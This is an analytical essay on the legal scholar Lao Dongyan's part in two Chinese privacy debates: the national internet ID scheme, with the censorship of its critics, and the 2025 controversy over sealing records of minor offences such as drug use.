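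Lao saw the privacy rationale for the internet ID as a facade. "The real intention is to step up the control of individual expressions online," she wrote, according to Bloomberg's *China’s Proposed Digital ID System Stokes Fears of Overreach*. The scheme's history gives her claim some support. The police ministry was filing patents for such an ID in 2015, and Jia Xiaoliang, a deputy director of the cyber police, proposed it to the national legislature in March 2024. But the police also investigate online fraud and would want better identity checks for that reason alone, so her claim about motive remains a reasonable suspicion.

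She then compared the ID to "installing monitors to watch everyone's online behavior". Taken literally, this goes too far, since the draft did not provide for tracking what people browse and limited the service to the data needed to issue IDs and verify users. Gong and Qu add that users could have their data deleted, or sue, but those remedies are not very reassuring against the police ministry. The draft also let officials withhold from users how they handled their data where confidentiality applied, without defining confidentiality. Two human rights groups, CHRD and ARTICLE 19, object to this in *China’s Draft Internet ID Measure Threatens to Tighten Online Censorship* (2025). They also overstate the risk when they write that users would hand the government their entire digital trail. Still, a record of registrations would make it easier to assemble such a trail from the platforms' data,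 which is a serious concern.

Lao's comparison with the health codes is the strongest part of her argument. People had already seen a phone app become a requirement for daily life, so calling the ID "voluntary" in the draft was little assurance that it would stay optional. If the ID became a requirement too, going online would become "a privilege that requires permission to enjoy", in Lao's words, quoted in Biometric Update's *China censors online criticism of digital ID plan*. Under the draft, departments responsible for health, railways, the post and other services were to promote the ID, and 81 apps began trying it within days.

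A user banned from Weibo can still post on other platforms. South China Morning Post's *China's censorship of voices critical of proposed cyberspace ID* argued that if every account depended on one internet ID number, the government could in theory order all platforms to block that person at once. This would work only if the other ways of registering disappeared, because somebody who lost the ID could otherwise go back to using a phone number.

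### The official case

The state news agency Xinhua replied to the critics through experts from government institutes. The East is Read's *Beijing's online ID initiative ignites debate* presents their answers alongside an essay by Zhao Hong, a law professor at Peking University.

Yu Rui, of the police ministry's First Research Institute, said that nobody had to apply, that platforms would keep their existing methods and that people could still browse without the ID. The experts argued that the service relied on a population database the government already had, and that platforms would no longer need to collect names, ID numbers and faces. Banks and phone companies could use it to check who was behind a suspicious account. Li Xinyou, of the State Information Center, expected it to cut companies' costs and pointed to similar systems in the European Union, Singapore and India. Three existing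 laws cited in the interview provide for such a service, and the one on fraud supports its voluntary use.

Prosecutors charged more than 34,000 people with telecom and online fraud in the first ten months of 2023, nearly 52% more than a year earlier, according to Gong and Qu. Real-name registration had already been compulsory for years, so it's not obvious that better identity checks would stop much of this fraud. Gong and Qu doubted that the app needed applicants' phone numbers on top of their ID numbers, and warned that a breach of one central database could do more harm than a leak from a single platform.

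Zhao thought that both companies and the state were prone to misuse personal data, but that people had fewer ways to refuse when the state collected it. She also argued that if a person needs a certificate to do something, the state is already regulating it by permission. Once every post leads back to a legal identity, people become more careful about what they say. Yu denied that the scheme amounted to "licensing internet access", but was describing the draft as written, whereas Zhao and Lao worried about what would happen after officials and large platforms had promoted the ID for a few years.

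Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, took a position between these two in comments to Bloomberg. He thought the draft was about privacy, not controlling content, but he noted that Chinese privacy rules usually protect people from companies and other citizens, not from the government. This seems right, and it explains why the two sides kept failing to address each other's arguments, since the officials were promising protection from Weibo and Taobao while Lao wanted protection from the police.

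### Deleted posts and a 90-day mute

Lao was one of several critics this time. Shen Kui of Peking University and Huang Yusheng, a philosopher at Tsinghua, also published critiques. The lawyer Du Zhaoyong predicted a "destructive" effect on the flow of information, and another lawyer, Wang Cailiang, asked the authorities to leave citizens a little privacy.

Censors deleted the posts by Lao, Shen and Huang, according to *This Week in Asian Law*, a digest from New York University's US-Asia Law Institute. Zhao's essay disappeared while The East is Read was preparing its translation. Weibo also blocked searches for terms such as "national internet ID".

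Huang received the harshest known penalty, a permanent ban from Weibo. Accounts of Lao's penalty differ. CHRD and ARTICLE 19 write that Weibo suspended her account, and IBTimes UK's *'Surveillance on Steroids'* gives the period as three months and the stated reason as "violating relevant rules". The South China Morning Post, in a report relayed by Biometric Update, states more precisely that Weibo muted her account, which had 800,000 followers, for 90 days. The mute outlasted the public consultation by about two months.

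Accounts aligned with the government had attacked her before the mute. Biometric Update does not name them or repeat their arguments, and CHRD and ARTICLE 19 mention only online harassment, so it is unclear whether anyone on that side answered her points about the health codes or the police. The best-documented replies came from Xinhua's experts.

One Weibo user, quoted by USAGM, called it a "clumsy show of democracy" to ask for opinions while stopping people from expressing them. Lao could presumably still have sent comments to the ministry, since a mute only stops public posts. Officials later reported more than 17,000 comments and said that the media and internet users supported the aim of protecting personal information. Because so many posts had been deleted, the officials' account is poor evidence of what people thought. Online criticism had almost disappeared by the time the final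 rules appeared, according to IBTimes UK.

### The final rules and the spread of the ID

Six government departments published the final rules in May 2025, and the rules took effect on 15 July. They stayed close to the draft on the points that Lao and Zhao had raised. Applying for an ID remained voluntary, but officials had not answered the fear that this choice would disappear. A platform may not ask a user who chooses the ID for other identity details unless a law requires them or the user agrees. If the platform has no duty to keep identity documents, the service should send it only the result of the check, according to the extracts in Yangcheng Evening News (2026).

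In August 2024, Anhui province's app for public services dropped login through the payment app Alipay, leaving only the internet ID and an electronic social security card. The operator said that evening that the quick login would return after an upgrade. The incident showed how people's choice of login could narrow without a change in the law, although they could still use the social security card instead of the internet ID.

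About 6 million people had applied for the national internet ID by May 2025. By July 2026 the figure was 40 million, with more than 530 apps and sites connected, according to the police ministry's cybersecurity bureau (2026). WeChat, Weibo, Taobao and the six largest state banks all accept the ID. Still, fewer than one in 25 of China's 1.1 billion internet users had one. The service had carried out 280 million verifications in total, or about seven for each registered person. That is far too few to monitor everyone's conduct, though a single verification may be enough to link an account to a name permanently.

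Two years after Lao's post, the ID had not become compulsory, and the great majority of people went online without it. The health code is an imperfect comparison because an epidemic gave officials a reason to impose it on everyone at once. Officials have, however, steadily encouraged use of the ID. The ministry counts 25 laws, regulations and policy documents that mention the service, and eight of them, all from its first year under the final rules, refer to it explicitly or encourage organisations to use it first. Zheng Fang, who works on artificial intelligence at Lao's university, expects people to eventually use the ID wherever they now show an identity card, including on trains and in hotels.

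Other rules could restrict access without the internet ID. In January 2026 the police ministry published a draft cybercrime law that would make platforms, banks and phone companies recheck users' identities when they see unusual activity on an account. Human Rights Watch (2026) objected that the law would also let the police bar people from basic services, such as getting a SIM card, with no clear way off the blacklist. Most people still register with a phone number, so losing the right to a new one could matter more to them than losing an internet ID.

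In November 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and ten other bodies issued the *Provisions on the Interoperability and Mutual Recognition of Distributed Digital Identity* (2026), which add a further identity built on the internet ID. From March 2027, people will be able to apply for a digital identity recorded on a state-run blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. The police will check applicants through the internet ID or similar channels. The provisions encourage using the new identity to log in to platforms, pay tax, buy transport tickets and identify users of the digital yuan.

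Applying for this identity is voluntary too, and service providers may not use records of identity checks for marketing profiles. But CHRD (2026) warned that the links could make it far easier for the authorities to connect a person's finances, movements and online activity. Lao had made much the same objection in May 2022, when Beijing linked its transport tickets to the health code.

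## The 2025 dispute over sealed drug-use records

At the end of November 2025, Lao joined an argument over Article 136 of the revised Public Security Administration Punishments Law. She defended the article, which limits the disclosure of personal information, against opponents who wanted the authorities to disclose more. The legislature's standing committee adopted the revision on 27 June 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

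The law lets the police punish minor offences without a court. They can issue warnings and fines, revoke licences and detain people for up to 15 days, or 20 for several offences, according to the *NPC Calendar* (2025) from NPC Observer, a site that follows the Chinese legislature. The nearly 200 offences, none of them crimes under Chinese law, include street brawls, petty theft, soliciting prostitutes and drug use. According to the magazine Xinmin Weekly, the police handled about 8 million such cases a year between 2019 and 2023.

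The records could affect people for years. A civil servant fined 500 yuan after a fight told a magazine that he had received no promotions or awards in the 12 years since, according to China Daily's *Amended law requires records of minor offenses to be sealed* (2025). A farmer in Shaanxi spent five days in detention for an assault, and his record later kept his daughter from qualifying as a teacher.

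Article 136 requires the police to seal the records of all these offences. In Dang's translation, the records "shall not be provided to any organisation or individual, nor disclosed publicly" (*China's move to seal records of minor offences like drug use*). There are two exceptions. State bodies can consult a record when they need it for a case, and other organisations can do so if national regulations entitle them to ask. Anyone who sees a sealed record must keep it confidential.

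### A job applicant before and after the rule

Suppose the police catch a man of 24 smoking cannabis and fine him 2,000 yuan. The maximum penalty for drug use is 15 days' detention or a fine of 3,000 yuan (Cao, 2025, *Sealing of drug-use records aids social rehabilitation*). At 30 he applies for a job as a bookkeeper. Before 2026 his chances depended partly on the local police, because some forces shared these records with employers. Now the police may share them only if a national regulation entitles the employer to ask. The regulations that legal experts cite cover jobs such as ride-hailing driver, kindergarten teacher and security guard, so his fine should stay hidden.

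If he applies to a kindergarten instead, the new rule doesn't help him, because the kindergarten can still ask the police about drug use and the existing regulations still bar him from the job.

The police also treat him much as before. When they discover drug use, they must register the person and arrange a rehabilitation programme with regular tests, and they end active monitoring only after three years without drugs, according to City News Service's *China Clarifies Sealing of Minor Offense Records Under Revised Law* (2025). *No Exit* (Lin, Sun and Amon, 2022) describes the police ministry's Dynamic Control System, which monitors registered drug users' movements and sends alerts to the police. Article 136 limits what the police tell other people, but not what they collect or how they use it.

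This matters for some of the people the rule is meant to help. Sixth Tone described a 26-year-old woman whom police had detained for three days over a fight with her boyfriend. Since then, her identity card had set off an alarm whenever she tried to take a high-speed train. The article suggested that such problems might ease in January, but the alarm seems to come from the authorities' own systems, and it is not clear that sealing her record would stop it.

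### The backlash and Lao's post

Few people outside the legal profession had noticed Article 136 until 27 November 2025, when a drug rehabilitation centre in Xinjiang posted a video about it on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The centre singled out drug use, although the rule covers every offence in the law. A local tourism bureau's account commented, "So which young master was using?", implying that lawmakers wanted to protect the children of the rich and powerful. *Understanding China's Controversy Over Sealing Petty Offense Records* (2025), an article in The Diplomat by two specialists on the legislature, recounts that the comment went viral. Both accounts belonged to official bodies, so the state's own publicity set off the dispute.

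Drug use angered people far more than brawling or theft. Many Chinese connect drugs with the opium trade and the national humiliations of the nineteenth century, and the government has preached zero tolerance for years. In China Daily's *Record-sealing rule concerns addressed*, Ji Ying, a law scholar in Beijing, also blamed the mistaken belief that the police would delete the records and that drug users could then enter any career. A blogger who defended the rule on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, found almost every comment hostile and argued with readers until three in the morning, according to Old T's *50 Common Misconceptions About Sealing Drug Use Records*.

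Much of the anger was directed at Zhao Hong, the Peking University law professor who had also criticised the internet ID. Zhao had defended sealing in several interviews. Wei Meng, of Dhurakij Pundit University in Thailand, summarises and attacks her case in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Legitimacy Boundaries of Professor Zhao Hong's Proposal* (2025). Zhao argued that drug use is an administrative offence and should not be confused with trafficking, and that the police keep the full record. She compared spreading such records to the ancient punishment of tattooing offenders' faces. Social media users accused her and other academics of slipping their own agenda into the law. A topic about "Professor Zhao Hong's bill" trended briefly on Weibo before censors removed it.

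Lao defended Zhao on Weibo on 30 November. No copy of her post has been found, and the only detailed account comes from a hostile paper, *Critiquing Tsinghua University Professor Lao Dongyan's Support* (2025), which relies on a report by the overseas Chinese news site Creaders. By this account, Lao indignantly called it a grave misreading to treat the rule as a privilege designed for one professor, and she objected to a witch-hunt that turned a question of law into one about scholars' private lives. She argued that experts normally help revise laws and that online abuse should not drive them out. She said that academics supported sealing the records because they believed in restrained punishment, rehabilitation and preventing discrimination, and that this did not mean condoning drug use.

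The post then drew a flood of critical and abusive comments. The account does not reproduce individual replies, so it does not show how many people objected to the rule and how many only insulted her. NPC Observer's *What the Controversy Over Sealing Petty-Offense Records Says About Public Engagement* (2025) independently names Lao and Zhao as the main targets of the backlash.

During the 2024 internet ID dispute, censors deleted Lao's post and Weibo muted her account. In 2025 Lao sided with the legislature, against a large and angry section of the public who thought the state was hiding too much. This time censors removed a topic that attacked Zhao, and state media ran a coordinated campaign to explain the rule, according to China Policy's *Public opinion turned against the sealing of public security violation records*.

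Her position is compatible with her earlier demands. In her text on misconceptions about facial recognition, she had wanted organisations to use personal data only for the purpose for which they collected it, and an employer's hiring decision has little to do with the purpose of a police fine. But her position is also in tension with her earlier warnings. The standard reassurance about Article 136 is that the police keep all the records, and Lao had warned for six years that officials who hold such data may misuse it.

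### Safety and the right to know

The critics' most serious argument was that people need to know about drug use to protect themselves. A parent wants to know whether the school bus driver has used drugs, and an employer may not want to put a drug user in charge of machinery. Defenders of the rule replied that sealed records are not deleted and that employers in sensitive occupations can still check them. That answers the most common fears, which were about drivers and kindergarten teachers.

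However, the exception covers only organisations acting under national regulations, so a family hiring a nanny seems to have no way to ask the police about a candidate's drug use. The protection depends on which jobs are regulated, and the legislature could have reduced public anxiety by publishing a complete list of them.

Meng makes a better objection in the paper on Zhao. Britain's Rehabilitation of Offenders Act of 1974 sets waiting periods by the length of the sentence and keeps some serious offences on the record permanently. Article 136 has no waiting period and treats someone caught once the same as someone caught repeatedly. The comparison is inexact because the British law deals with criminal convictions and the Chinese rule only with lesser violations. Still, a rule that sealed drug records after, say, three clean years would have been easier to defend, and the police already use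 that period to decide when to stop monitoring.

Official figures suggest that most people with drug-use records have stopped using drugs. Cao reports that at the end of May 2025 China had 710,000 drug users and more than 4.33 million people who had gone three years without relapse. By that count, about six in seven had quit, though the true share is probably lower because the police don't detect every relapse. An employer who rejected everyone with a drug record would still turn away mostly people who had quit, and unemployment is unlikely to help them stay off drugs.

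Luo Xiang, a criminal lawyer with a large Bilibili following, welcomed the rule but thought its success would depend on stopping companies from abusing background checks, according to China Policy's *Is PRC legal reform ahead of public*. Participants in the public debate mostly overlooked this weakness. Sealing police files achieves less than either side assumed if employers can ask applicants about their past and reject those who refuse to answer.

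### The suspicion that the rule protects the privileged

The "young master" comment expressed a suspicion that lawmakers had written Article 136 for well-connected families. Nobody produced evidence of this, and the history of the rule suggests otherwise. Zhu Zhengfu, a deputy to the National People's Congress, had campaigned for sealing for years. According to Xinmin Weekly, many people had asked for it during public consultations on the law. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a similar system for minor crimes, which are more serious than the offences in Article 136. Because the Party's leadership had already endorsed the idea, a law professor would not have needed to introduce it covertly.

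Celebrities also gain little from sealed records. Xinmin Weekly found that people argued most angrily over whether entertainers who had taken drugs could return to work. Culture regulators can still look up these entertainers' records, the broadcasting authority has told producers since 2014 not to hire them, and the performers' association can impose boycotts lasting from one year to life. The police can still publicly announce an entertainer's drug use.

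The rule does protect an official's son, who has none of these restrictions, but it protects a delivery driver's son equally. The driver's son probably needs it more, because he can't rely on his father's contacts to find a job. The suspicion makes more sense as a complaint about the police. If penalties are secret, outsiders will have more trouble finding out whether officers go easy on powerful families. This is a real drawback of sealing, and one might have expected Lao to take it seriously, since she had written so much about unaccountable officials.

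The legislature's procedure made the dispute worse. The second draft, in June 2024, would have sealed only minors' records. The third extended sealing to adults, and Caixin's *Public Security Offense Records Poised for Comprehensive Sealing* (2025) explained the change on 26 June 2025, one day before the committee passed the law. The timeline in NPC Observer's *Public Security Administration Punishments Law of the People's Republic of China* shows that the public could comment on the first two drafts but not on the third.

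NPC Observer considers the charge of improper influence a conspiracy theory and finds that the committee followed its rules. But it thinks the legislature's methods of informing and consulting the public may not be working. On 23 December the legislature's officials replied that special interests do not influence lawmaking, and that they had received no objections to Article 136 until late November. Five months without objections, followed by an uproar, suggests that few people had heard of the rule.

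### The critique from Party theory

The hostile paper on Lao appeared on 9 December on Preprints.org, which hosts research before peer review. Its author is probably Meng, whose paper on Zhao appeared there the same day with the same structure and much of the same vocabulary. Another paper in this style, *The Class Effects and National Security Tensions* (2025), criticises Yin Bo, a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law. The series shows how a critic can turn official doctrine against legal scholars, but it is not evidence of how many people agree.

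The author judges Lao by Marxist legal theory, which examines whose class interests a law serves, and by Xi Jinping Thought on the Rule of Law, the Party's official legal doctrine. The author also applies the doctrine on national security, which makes the people's safety its main purpose and political security its foundation. The author does give Lao credit for separating administrative offences from crimes and for opposing trial by public opinion.

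The first complaint is that Lao reduces "the people" to offenders and forgets the law-abiding majority. Judging by the reported post, she did say little about the fears of parents and employers. But the police handle about 40 million of these cases in five years, and the consequences can reach the offenders' children. Even allowing for repeat offenders, that is far too many people to treat as a small group outside "the people".

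Another criticism is that Lao reduced security, development and rights to a contest between the state and the individual. This fits her argument about the internet ID reasonably well, but not the dispute over drug records, where she supported a state measure and the conflict was between people with a record and people who wanted to see it.

The author then accuses Lao of counting risks on one side only. In the author's account, she traces how disclosure leads to stigma, discrimination and failed rehabilitation but ignores how sealing could deprive communities of information and make them less safe. The objection would be fair against a full study of the rule, but the author takes much of this chain of reasoning from Beijing newspaper articles about the rule, not from Lao's post, and then blames her for what it leaves out. The preprint also contains no figures for the danger from sealing.

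The complaint about the internet ID has more substance. The author objects that Lao compared the system to monitors instead of examining how it checks identities, who has access and who supervises it. But the author does not answer her stronger argument, which draws on the health codes, and does not provide the missing technical analysis either.

Another charge is that Lao lumped reasonable critics together with people who were merely abusive. NPC Observer gives this some support, since it describes most criticism of Article 136 as about the substance of the rule. But the points attributed to Lao mainly concern personal attacks on scholars, and it was fair to call those a witch-hunt.

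The larger problem is that the author treats Lao's support for sealing as contrary to Xi Jinping Thought, even though the Central Committee's own 2024 decision had called for sealing the records of minor crimes.

The post of 30 November 2025 shows that Lao could use Weibo again after being muted in 2024. It is unclear whether her account is still active, and no public statement by her on privacy or surveillance is known from 2026. She has no known comment on the police ministry's draft cybercrime law or the new digital identity, though both raised questions she had written about for years.
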